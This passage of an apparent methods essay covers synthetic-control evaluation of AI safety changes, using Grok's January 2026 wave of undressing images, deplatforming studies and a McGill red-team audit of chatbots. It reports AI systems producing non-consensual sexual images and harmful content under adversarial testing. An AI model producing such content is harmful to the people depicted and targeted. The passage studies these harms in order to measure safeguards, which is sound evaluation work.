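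With several donors, the averaging method affects the severity at which spillover appears in the counterfactual. Suppose two donors with equal weights each had 90 incidents of severity 3 and 10 of severity 5, and displaced users raise one donor's severity-5 count to 14. Mixture averaging puts 12 severity-5 incidents in the counterfactual, two too many. Quantile averaging keeps the severity-5 count at 10 but creates four incidents of severity 4, because at those ranks one donor is at 5 and the other is still at 3, so an analyst who looked only at severity 5 would miss the spillover.

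### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own website and app and also answers publicly on the social network X through the account @Grok. During December 2025, users increasingly asked that account to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 of the images the account generated and 50,000 requests. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Its follow-up brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), covers the restrictions that came next.

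| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics takes its first sample: 53% of images show people in minimal attire |
| 7 January | Wired and AI Forensics report fully explicit material on Grok's own website |
| 9 January | X limits image generation and editing to paid subscribers |
| 13–14 January | Second sample: below 10% |
| 15 January | X announces measures to stop @Grok from creating intimate images of people |
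| 20 January | AI Forensics reports that Grok can still generate sexualised images of individuals |

The second sample predates the 15 January announcement, so the announced filter can't explain the fall unless X had switched it on early. AI Forensics concluded that X had put some safeguards in place, which is plausible, but the people making requests had changed too. Verified users accounted for 22% of image generations before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards.

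This change alone could have produced the fall. If 10% of verified users' images had shown people in minimal attire all along, the share among everyone else must have been about 65% to give an overall 53%. Removing everyone else would then bring the share down to 10% without any new safeguard. There is no particular reason to think the two groups differed that much, but the brief doesn't give separate figures for them, so we can't rule it out.

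A share also doesn't measure how many images there were. If verified users went on making as many images as before and everyone else stopped, total output fell by 78% and the number of images of people in minimal attire fell by at least 96%, more than the share did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which 23,000 showed children. But sexualised images are a different category from images of people in minimal attire, and without a matching estimate for the period after the restrictions, the figure can't show a change.

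The samples are also a poor guide to the gravest cases. Minimal attire is a yes-or-no measure, so a swimsuit picture of a consenting adult counts the same as a degrading image of someone who never agreed to it. In the first sample, 2% of images showed people who appeared to be minors, though not necessarily in minimal attire. The brief has no corresponding figure for 13–14 January. Publicity may also have changed users' behaviour between the samples. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and Musk had warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

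The samples also don't show whether users moved from X to Grok's own service. AI Forensics found much more explicit material on that service than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. It analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. But the first report of such material came two days before X limited image generation to subscribers, so people were already making it when everyone could still generate images on X. Users who lost access on X could therefore have moved to Grok's own service, but the material isn't evidence that they did. The brief also points out that the EU's Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's website and app, so the company was under more legal pressure to restrict image generation on X.

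Later reports don't settle the matter. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing Wired, said dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's site, but these could have been new or old and never removed. The same month, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) cited a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Without a comparable share from before January, we can't tell whether this reflects displacement or how people had always used the service. By November, two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

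To find out whether users moved, somebody would have to sample X, Grok's own service and rival image generators in the same way before and after 9 January. The company that runs both X and Grok could do better, because it might be able to link accounts and count how many people who had requested such images on X started requesting them on Grok's website after losing access. An outside analyst using synthetic control should in any case exclude Grok's website from the donor pool and treat every other lightly restricted image generator as possibly affected.

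Files that move between platforms are easier to track than users who do. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after Civitai, another site for sharing image-generation models, banned content depicting real people. An earlier survey in the same paper had found 33,804 models on Civitai that replicated real people. Banned material can therefore reappear on a plausible donor platform, but these counts don't measure how many people kept using it.

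### A quiet rule change on social media

The most careful test of displacement comes from social media. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, studied a Google rule introduced on 27 July 2022 that required Play Store apps to moderate violent threats and misinformation about sensitive events more strictly. Gettr was already in the store and risked removal. Truth Social had applied to join, and Google rejected it in August for inadequate moderation before admitting it in October. Gab, a similar platform that Google had expelled in 2017, had nothing to gain from complying, so McRae used it as the comparison.

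The data cover more than 28 million posts by 62,000 users between February 2021 and December 2024. Software scored each post from 0 to 1 for how threatening it was. McRae made three comparisons at once: posts before the rule with posts after it, users who had posted more threats with users who had posted fewer, and the two exposed platforms, Gettr and Truth Social, with Gab. The more threatening a user's earlier posts had been, the more their scores fell after the rule, relative to Gab. For each standard deviation in how threatening the earlier posts were, this extra fall was 44% of the average score on Gettr and 26% on Truth Social.

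The fall also grew steadily from the least to the most threatening tenth of users. In the top tenth, scores fell by 125% of the platform's average on Gettr, 80% on Truth Social and just under 25% on Gab. A fall of more than 100% is possible because these users started far above the average. McRae sorted people by their past behaviour, so these results aren't quantile effects, although the pattern is what one would hope to see after a safety change.

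When users are sorted by past behaviour, some land in the top tenth because a few of their posts happened to score high, and their average will drop afterwards whatever the platform does. The comparison with Gab removes this artificial drop only if chance plays an equal part there. But users had averaged about 34 posts before the rule on Gettr, 198 on Truth Social and 578 on Gab, so chance matters most on Gettr and least on Gab. The estimated falls follow the same order. Because the ranking uses posts right up to the rule, the artificial drop would begin on the same day as any real effect, so timing can't separate the two. The artificial drop probably doesn't explain everything, since the most threatening users' scores kept falling for another month, but the 44% estimate may be too high.

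McRae found little sign that the threats moved to Gab. Among 2,555 people active on both Gettr and Gab, threat scores on Gab changed no differently from those of other Gab users. People who left Gettr after the rule posted more threatening content on Gab just before they left, then returned to their usual level. Gettr users who joined Gab immediately after the rule were at first less threatening than other new members. More people left Gettr in the months after the rule, and the most threatening were 13–15 percentage points more likely than the least threatening to have mentioned moderation shortly before leaving.

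These tests suggest that large-scale movement to Gab is unlikely, but they could have missed some users who moved. McRae matched people across platforms by identical usernames, which overlooks anyone who picked a new name. The main tests measure how threatening the average post was, so a person who posted more often on Gab, but no more threateningly, would not raise the score. McRae also acknowledges that users who left may have gone to platforms outside the study.

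The study also gives mixed evidence on whether the heaviest misusers are the most likely to leave. After the rule, users who were more threatening left Gettr sooner than others, but they stayed longer on Truth Social and Gab. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that users in the tail of the distribution are always the most likely to leave.

### What happened after bans and shutdowns

McRae found no press coverage of Google's rule, which left users free to keep posting. Studies of more drastic or more public measures have more often found that people moved to other platforms. McRae cites work showing that app-store removals pushed users to fringe platforms, and a study by Rizzi in which Twitter's hate-speech policy reduced hate on Twitter but increased it on Parler, a less moderated rival. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward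 Them* (2024) summarises research finding that Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms when Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021.

Parler itself later adopted stricter moderation. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity on the platform then fell on every measure the study used. It also notes that some users had moved to Rumble, Gab and Telegram, and data from Parler can't include what they posted there.

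Reddit's bans provide the best evidence about a receiving platform, because many of the people affected moved to Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with minimal moderation. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) counted posts and comments in the corresponding Voat communities from 90 days before each ban to 90 days after.

| Banned community | Voat activity before | Voat activity after | Share discussing migration, before → after |
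|---|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate (2015) | 180 | 46,750 | 3.81% → 0.56% |
| GreatAwakening (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 | 0.11% → 0.43% |
| CringeAnarchy (2019) | 369 | 2,048 | 6.33% → 0.81% |

For FatPeopleHate, the share of activity that discussed moving between platforms fell by 85%, but the number of such posts and comments rose from about 7 to about 260. An analyst who tracked only the share would miss this increase, which came as the community arrived. The study measures activity and discussion of migration but doesn't follow individual users, so it can't show who moved. In addition, activity in the CringeAnarchy community had started to rise before the ban.

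The newcomers may have affected people who had nothing to do with the bans. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) found that the average toxicity score of six Voat communities about ordinary subjects, such as games, technology and funny pictures, doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018. In Voat's community for funny content, the score rose from about 0.10 to over 0.25, while the score in Reddit's counterpart stayed at about 0.13.

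An analyst who used the Voat community as the donor for Reddit's would have concluded that the bans cut toxicity on Reddit by about 0.15, when it had not changed. Reddit's six communities were about 158 times as active as Voat's, so even a tiny fraction of Reddit's users could transform Voat by moving there. The researchers rightly call their results descriptive, because toxicity on Voat rose gradually, without a clear break at any ban, and Voat's permissive rules could have attracted toxic users anyway.

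Other studies find only partial displacement. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* that after Reddit removed about 2,000 communities in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left and the rest became 4.1% less toxic on average. A small group of those who stayed became much more toxic, which the average does not show. The study of influencers found that banning them reduced the overall online attention they received.

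Users of AI services plausibly move most when they lose access altogether and the change is widely discussed. If so, X's limit of 9 January carried a much higher risk of users moving than an ordinary filter would, because it was front-page news and shut out users who had made 78% of the images. The Twitter study is a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction between losing access and being filtered, since a policy on hate speech isn't a ban on users in general.

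### Correcting for affected donors

The usual remedy is to drop any donor that the change may have affected, which is simple but often discards the best match. Di Stefano and Mellace illustrate this with a well-known study of how reunification affected West Germany's income per person. Austria received 42% of the weight, but as a neighbour and trading partner it may have been affected too. Leaving it out made the fit before reunification much worse and the estimated loss about 42% larger on average than under their own method. An AI evaluator has few donors to spare, and if users move widely between platforms, every donor may be affected.

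Their inclusive method keeps the affected donors and builds a synthetic version of each of them too, with the treated platform among the possible donors. For one affected donor, let w be its weight in the synthetic treated platform and l the treated platform's weight in the synthetic donor. If both combinations would have fitted without the change, the two estimates are

$$\hat\theta=\theta-w\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat\gamma=\gamma-l\theta,$$

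and solving them gives

$$\theta=\frac{\hat\theta+w\hat\gamma}{1-wl}.$$

In the opening example, each platform is the other's only donor, so w and l are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The data show a gap of 4 between the platforms, but not how much of it arose on each. The method therefore needs some donors that the change did not affect.

The example now includes two unaffected donors, C and D. C has 6 severe incidents per million in both periods, and D has 14. The affected donor, B, has a weight of 0.5 in the synthetic treated platform, and C and D have 0.25 each. B's synthetic version uses the same weights, with the treated platform in B's place.

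| Severe incidents per million | Before | After | Synthetic version after | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated platform | 10 | 8 | 11 | −3 | −2 |
| Donor B | 10 | 12 | 9 | +3 | +2 |

The formula gives (−3 + 0.5 × 3)/(1 − 0.25) = −2. The method also recovers the spillover of +2, so an analyst can multiply each effect by the platform's number of conversations and see that total harm did not change. A permutation test on the uncorrected figures would also have been misleading, because the treated platform's effect only ties with B's in absolute size.

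Dropping B would have worked as well here, since C and D alone average 10. The inclusive method is useful when the unaffected donors fit poorly by themselves and the affected one carries information about how to weight them. But it can magnify errors in the fits. If both synthetic platforms are too high by 1 point, the corrected effect is off by 2 points when w and l are both 0.5, and by 10 when they are both 0.9. *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) examines an alternative that first replaces each affected donor with a synthetic version and then runs the ordinary method. If those versions use only unaffected donors, the alternative avoids the feedback between the two platforms but loses information.

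Cao and Dowd instead model the spillovers. The analyst specifies their pattern in advance, such as which donors can be affected or how the effect declines with distance, and estimates their size from the data. Suppose an analyst assumes that spillovers are proportional to the share of the treated platform's users who also use each donor, and that all the platforms' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. One donor has a share of 30%, and its severe incidents rise by 5 per million. Another has a share of 10%, and its severe incidents rise by 3 per million. The 20-point difference in shares accounts for the difference of 2 per million, so the spillovers are 3 and 1 per million. That leaves a general rise of 2 per million, which the treated platform would also have had without the filter. If its rate stayed the same, the filter's effect is −2 per million, while an equal average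 of the two donors would have given −4.

This can work even when every donor is affected, but it depends on the assumed pattern of spillovers. If the change raises every donor's figures by the same amount, the donors still agree with one another and their figures don't reveal the spillover. Cao and Dowd provide a test of whether the assumed pattern fits the data. When they applied their method to California's tobacco programme, they found evidence of spillovers even among the 38 states that the original study had treated as unaffected. Adjusting for these spillovers made the estimated fall in smoking smaller in each of the first four years, possibly because cigarette sales had shifted to Nevada, which had a large weight.

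All of these corrections require the analyst to know, or guess, where users went. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, try to infer this from the data. They use the donors' earlier figures to forecast each donor's value just after the change, and exclude a donor if its actual value falls outside a chosen range. But a jailbreak or a new model in the same month would also make the forecast wrong, and the method can't distinguish these from displaced users. The paper gives bounds on the bias from excluding a valid donor or keeping an invalid one.

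Detection is harder still when incidents are rare. A rise from 100 expected severe incidents to 120 would stand out, but a rise from 10 to 12 would go unnoticed because the 80% range around 10 runs from about 6 to 14. An 80% range also wrongly excludes one unaffected donor in five, so with six independent donors there is a 74% chance of losing at least one. Methods that choose donors for their fit don't address the problem of affected donors. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that no donor is affected.

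None of these remedies appears to have been extended to whole distributions. They estimate effects on a single outcome such as income or cigarette sales, as does a more recent approach in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025). The algebra of the inclusive method does carry over, however. Under mixture averaging, the analyst can apply the formula to the share of conversations worse than each severity, with the same w and l throughout. Substituting one synthetic platform into the other leaves a counterfactual made only of unaffected donors, where each has the weight

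$$\frac{w_j+w\,l_j}{1-wl}.$$

Here $w_j$ and $l_j$ are unaffected donor j's weights in the two synthetic platforms. If the original weights are non-negative and sum to one, the corrected weights are too, so the result is a valid distribution. The same holds for quantile averaging. In the example, C and D each get a weight of (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25)/0.75, or one half. There is no theory of the correction's sampling error, and no evidence of how it behaves when a severity level has only ten incidents. If displaced users choose the platforms with the most severe harm, the remaining unaffected donors may have tails too light to match the treated platform's.

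## Comparison platforms that change at the same time

A donor can also stop being a stable comparison even if no users join or leave. Its operator may add the same safeguard as the treated platform, by choice or because the same law applies. The two services may share a model or a moderation tool, so one update changes both. The donor may also release a new model, or a new form of misuse may affect it more than other platforms. All of these things happened to large AI services in 2025 and 2026.

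### Copied safeguards and common laws

Suppose a filter lowers severe incidents on the treated platform from 10 to 6 per million conversations, and the rate would otherwise have stayed at 10. The filter's effect is −4. In the same month the donors copy it, and their rate falls from 10 to 7. The synthetic platform is then at 7, so the analyst estimates an effect of only −1. If $\delta_j$ is the effect of donor j's own safeguard on its rate, the estimate is

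$$\hat\theta=\theta-\sum_j w_j\delta_j,$$

or −4 − (−3) = −1. Displaced users bias the estimate through the same formula, but they usually make the filter look better than it is, while copying makes it look worse. If both happen, the errors can cancel and leave the right answer by accident.

Copying can also change which incidents the filter appears to prevent. In this example, every platform starts with the same incidents, and the donors' safeguards act only on the serious ones.

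| Incidents per million conversations | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every platform before | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Treated platform after | 810 | 72 | 6 |
| Donors after | 900 | 81 | 7 |
| True effect | −90 (−10%) | −18 (−20%) | −4 (−40%) |
| Estimated effect | −90 (−10%) | −9 (−10%) | −1 (−10%) |

Percentages are shares of the figure before the filter. The filter works best on the most severe incidents, but the estimated reduction is 10% at every severity.

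If only some donors copy the filter, the result also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one of two equally weighted donors stays at 10 severity-5 incidents and the other falls to 4. Mixture averaging gives 7, as before, but quantile averaging gives 4, the lower of the two figures. With quantile averaging, the treated platform's 6 incidents look like an increase of 2.

AI platforms often introduce safeguards at nearly the same time. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out stricter rules for conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds. It also mentioned local helplines in ChatGPT and an early rollout of a model that predicts whether a user is under 18. The same day, Anthropic described a classifier on Claude.ai that detects conversations about suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with helplines. It was developing another classifier to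 detect signs that a user might be underage. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, reports that Meta had adopted age inference in October. This doesn't prove that one company copied another, but the bias is the same if they all reacted to the same pressure.

Much of that pressure was public. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven chatbot makers to provide information on how they measure, test and monitor their products' effects on children, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Such an inquiry doesn't require new safeguards, but a company that has to describe its safeguards has a good reason to improve them. Anthropic was not on the list and introduced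 similar measures within months, so a company's absence from an inquiry is weak evidence that it would be a stable donor.

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). In October, New York added a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, effective 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An evaluator of a self-harm safeguard launched in January would have trouble finding a donor that no new law covered. Most of the laws exempt chatbots with narrow business functions, but a customer-service bot has very different users from a companion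 app.

The European Union's rules cover nearly every large provider at once. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission can demand evaluations, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) describes steps that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each took to comply. Image generators had a more specific deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their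 consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards. A company that launched an image filter that autumn would have had few donors in the EU market that were not also working on one.

Whether −1 is wrong depends on which counterfactual the evaluator means. If the donors copied the filter and the treated platform would otherwise have done nothing, the effect is −4. If a law forced all of them to act, and the treated platform would have met the legal minimum anyway, its counterfactual rate is 7. In that case, −1 is a fair estimate of what its filter added to the minimum, and a company that claimed −4 would be taking credit for the law's effect. The evaluator should decide which counterfactual to use before choosing donors.

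We also can't infer from a legal duty how much a donor's harm changed. In the McGill study, chatbots offered a helpline or similar resource in 49 of 84 test conversations about self-harm, but in three of those 49 they produced the harmful content anyway. A donor can comply with a referral law and remain almost as dangerous as before, or it can become much safer because the company did more than the law required.

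### Shared models and suppliers

Many AI services are built on another company's model. Steel and colleagues point out that an app that uses a model through its developer interface (the API) inherits that model's baseline safety. They did not test any such apps, but the reasoning is sound unless the app adds protections of its own. If OpenAI makes a model safer, a companion app that runs on the same version gets safer too. If that app has a weight of 0.5 in the synthetic platform and gets half of the improvement, the estimated effect would be −3 when the true effect is −4.

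Platforms can also change at the same time because they share a supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, to direct users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders to crisis support. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism. If all three companies adopted that service at the same time, none of them would be an unaffected donor for evaluating another's safeguard against extremism.

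Outsiders often can't tell what platforms share. Meta and Google have released moderation classifiers for other developers, but Steel and colleagues found that neither company discloses whether the same classifiers protect its own assistant. A single chatbot can also run on more than one model. When Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT's free app, it used a small model 93% of the time and a more powerful one 7% of the time, sometimes switching partway through a conversation. An unannounced change in that mix could alter the rate of harm.

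Shared components also weaken the permutation test. If three of six donors run on one model, any update to that model affects all three, so the seven platforms behave more like five independent ones. If the treated platform ranks first, the evidence is then weaker than a p-value of 1/7 suggests.

### New models at different times

Google released a new version of its Gemini Flash model during the McGill study, and the researchers repeated their tests on it. The overall share of tests that ended in harmful content rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but the rates for individual kinds of harm changed a great deal.

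| Tests that ended in harmful content | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing child self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Help with terrorism (English) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Help with making non-consensual intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All kinds | 58% | 62% |

These numbers are small. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a difference as large as the one for self-harm about 4% of the time, and as large as the one for cyberbullying about 2% of the time. The researchers also compared several kinds of harm, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. Still, the figures are a good reason not to accept a donor just because its total is steady. If Gemini had been a donor for a safeguard introduced elsewhere that month, the comparison would have understated the benefit of a self-harm safeguard,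 because Gemini itself improved on self-harm, and overstated the benefit of a cyberbullying safeguard, because Gemini got worse on cyberbullying.

A company's release notes don't list every date on which a donor changed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics and recorded the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, although it refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every other topic. Refusals to repeat an encyclopedia article are hardly a measure of harm, but they can reveal changes that the company didn't announce.

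A new feature can increase a harm that a safeguard reduces. OpenAI added age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026 and expected to launch an "adult mode" in the same quarter, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). If adult mode had launched on schedule, ChatGPT's quarterly figures for sexual content would have combined the effects of tighter rules for suspected minors and looser ones for verified adults. That would have made ChatGPT a poor donor and made the effect of age prediction hard to estimate with any donors.

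### Misuse that reaches one platform first

A new form of misuse may spread on one platform and barely affect others. The wave of requests to undress people in photographs in January 2026 centred on Grok, while ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana were "far less visibly abused at scale", according to CIR's *Grok'd*. Grok answers in public, so abuse there is more visible. Suppose another image generator added a filter that month, and Grok was a donor with a weight of 0.2 in its synthetic control. If severe incidents on Grok rose from 10 to 110 per million images, the counterfactual would rise by 20 per million, and a filter that did nothing would appear to prevent that many incidents. This violates the condition that the weights remain valid after the change, even if every platform had followed the same trend for a year beforehand.

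### Safeguards that follow a crisis

Companies seldom pick the date of a safety change at random. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* links the feature to the FTC's inquiry and to several wrongful-death lawsuits, including one over a teenage boy's suicide. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, because its staff had reviewed the killer's account months earlier and the company had not reported it. Such shootings are so rare that another one linked to ChatGPT would almost certainly not have happened in the following month, even without the new threshold.

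A filter added after a spike in harm will seem to work if the spike would have faded anyway. Synthetic control does not automatically solve this, because the spike affects the weights. Suppose the treated platform has 10 severe incidents per million conversations in months 1 to 3 and 20 in month 4. At the start of month 5 it adds a filter that has no effect, and the rate returns to 10 on its own. Donor A's rate is steady at 5 and donor B's at 20.

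| Months used to fit the weights | Weight on donor B | Counterfactual in month 5 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 only | 1 | 20 | −10 |
| Months 1 to 4, averaging the monthly weights | 1/2 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| Months 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 10 | 0 |

Fitting to month 4 alone gives a perfect match before the change and the worst estimate after it. The spike made an ordinary platform temporarily resemble a bad one, and the estimate would be correct only if the resemblance lasted. Leaving out the spike gives the right answer here only because the spike would have ended without the filter. If it would have continued at 20, the filter prevented 10 incidents per million, and the estimate in the last row includes none of them.

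To judge whether harm would have fallen without the safeguard, an analyst can check how quickly earlier spikes faded on the treated platform, or on donor platforms, when no safeguard followed. The permutation test should use these spikes too. Most false treatment dates fall in quiet months, when there is no spike to fade, so they understate how much harm falls without a safeguard. Giving each donor a false date just after its own worst month is fairer.

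The social network X shows how much a rate can move around a change of policy. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026), a review of research on Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022, reports that posts with hateful terms jumped from 84 an hour in the week before to 398 an hour just after the deal closed. The rate soon fell, perhaps nearly to its earlier level. One of the better studies found about 50% more hateful posts after the takeover, but the rise began before the policies changed, and swings caused by political events seem to have mattered more. If X had introduced a strict filter at the peak, the company could have credited the filter with a large fall that would have happened anyway.

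People may also anticipate a change, so its effects can begin before the official date. Users posted more slurs some weeks before the takeover, and companies often comply with a law before its deadline. In such cases, the analyst should fit the weights only to data from before these early effects began.

### How different four chatbots are at the start

The McGill study shows how hard it would be to build a synthetic version of any large chatbot. In May and June 2026, the researchers had a language model play a determined user trying to obtain harmful content in a long conversation. The content covered six kinds of harm in a Canadian bill, including encouragement of child self-harm, incitement to violence and help with non-consensual intimate images. A second model, from a company outside the study, judged the answers. The chatbot produced the harmful content in full in 145 (35%) of 420 test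 conversations in English and French.

| Share of 60 test conversations ending in harmful content | Through the developer interface | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

The 35% is an average over these seven systems under attack, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter harm. The underlying score measures how convincing and specific an answer is, not how severe the harm is. The researchers note, for example, that a person could act directly on the self-harm content, while the successes on intimate images only pointed to tools. These limitations hardly matter for choosing donors because the gaps between the apps are so large.

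If Gemini's app were the treated platform, no weighted average of the other three could exceed 38%, which is far below Gemini's 67%. Only ChatGPT's app falls between two well-separated donors. Weighting Gemini at 53% and Claude at 47% reproduces ChatGPT's total exactly, but it averages one of the most permissive products with one of the most resistant. Because these donors are so far apart, any shock that affects weak platforms more than strong ones causes a large error.

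A synthetic ChatGPT that matches the total also differs from ChatGPT in the kinds of harm. ChatGPT's app helped with intimate images in all six tests, and Claude's did in four. Even if Gemini's app had always helped, the synthetic ChatGPT would have helped in at most 84% of cases. With Meta AI in Claude's place, the figure would be at most 69%. Six tests are too few to be sure of these gaps, and a real evaluation would need many more for each kind of harm.

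Claude and Meta AI have nearly equal totals, but for different reasons. Meta AI's low rate depends on a filter that blocked 87% of the conversations outright, often at a harmless opening question, while Claude's depends almost entirely on the model's own refusals. A new way to get around filters could double harm on Meta AI and leave Claude's rate unchanged. An equal starting rate is therefore much weaker evidence that a platform is a good donor than an equal response to past shocks.

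The researchers ran each test up to three times, and in 27% of cases the chatbot produced the content in some runs but not in others. For Gemini, this happened in half of the cases. Some of this variation comes from the model that played the user, because it wrote new messages each time. A donor that passes a test once may therefore easily fail when the test is repeated.

### Choosing donors before seeing the results

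An analyst who chooses donors after seeing the estimates can usually find a combination that makes the safeguard look good or bad. Choosing donors in the following order is safer.

1. Describe the safety change: its date, the harms and severities it should affect, and whether it changes the model, a filter around the model or the rules for accounts. State what the treated platform would have done without it.
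2. For each candidate, record the models it runs on, its suppliers of moderation, helplines and age checks, the laws and inquiries that cover it, and the dates of its releases and safeguards.
3. Exclude candidates that share the changed component, or that adopted a similar safeguard within a fixed period around the change, for example six months before to three months after.
4. Test the remaining candidates and the treated platform every month with the same set of conversations and the same judge, beginning well before the change. Check that the donors surround the treated platform for each kind of harm.
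5. Fit the weights to months before any spike or anticipation, publish them, and only then obtain the harm figures for the months after the change.
6. Report the estimate again with each donor left out.

The third step has to rely on documents and dates. A donor should be excluded only if the analyst can name a cause for the change in its harm rate that the treated platform did not share, and somebody who hasn't seen the harm figures should make that decision. If a jailbreak raised harm everywhere, excluding every donor whose rate moved after the safety change would remove the donors that show what would have happened to the treated platform without it.

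Monthly testing is affordable. The whole McGill study cost about $42 in model access fees, although the researchers also ran one model on their own hardware and used the consumer apps for free. The number of tests matters more than the price, because with 60 conversations in each month and a rate near 50%, a difference of up to 18 percentage points could easily be chance. With 600 conversations, that falls to 6 points. Both margins would be rather larger if the conversations repeat the same few requests. These tests can detect a change in a donor's model or filter, but not in its users.

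Applying the procedure strictly may leave no donor platforms. For a self-harm safeguard that ChatGPT introduced in the winter of 2025–26, Meta AI and Claude would be excluded because their operators had recently added safeguards for minors or people in crisis. Gemini might remain, but its owner had received the FTC's order and used the same crisis contractor. Even if Gemini remained, one donor is too few, and the analyst should say that a comparison with other platforms cannot show whether the safeguard reduced harm.

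### Comparisons within one platform

A company can avoid outside donors by delaying the safeguard for some of its own users. After the full launch, it could create such a comparison group only by switching the safeguard off for some people, which would be much harder to defend.

One way is to withhold the change from a random group of users, called a holdout, as in the A/B tests that OpenAI runs before a launch. Both groups have the same model, reviewers and news in the same weeks, so the holdout's distribution of harm estimates the counterfactual without weights. The design assumes that users stay in their group and that one group's treatment does not affect the other, but either assumption may fail. Someone the filter refuses may open a second account that lands in the holdout, which lowers harm in the filtered group and raises it in the holdout. Users also share workarounds, and an image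 made by someone in the holdout can humiliate someone in the filtered group. Publicity about the change may deter both groups equally, in which case the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

The rarity of severe incidents also limits holdouts. If the rest of the platform is very large, the holdout needs about 23 expected severe incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the severe-incident rate. At 10 incidents per million conversations, the holdout must include 2.3 million conversations. The filter could have prevented about half of those 23 incidents, which is a serious objection when an incident may mean a death. Some holdouts would also be illegal. Tobey and colleagues note that most companion-chatbot laws make a crisis protocol a condition of offering the service. Holdouts are easiest to justify for mild harms, or when nobody knows whether a safeguard helps.

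A staggered rollout gives every group the safeguard, but at different times, and uses the groups still waiting as the comparison. It assumes that harm in the early and late groups would have moved in parallel without the safeguard, which is likely if the order is random. If the company starts with the groups where harm has just spiked, the same timing problem arises within the platform. The method also assumes that the late groups don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the safeguard.

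Another error is to choose control groups that already have the safeguard. Suppose two groups each start at 10 severe incidents per million, and the filter prevents 2 of these in its first month and 4 in its second as engineers improve it.

| Severe incidents per million | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (filter from month 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Late group (filter from month 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

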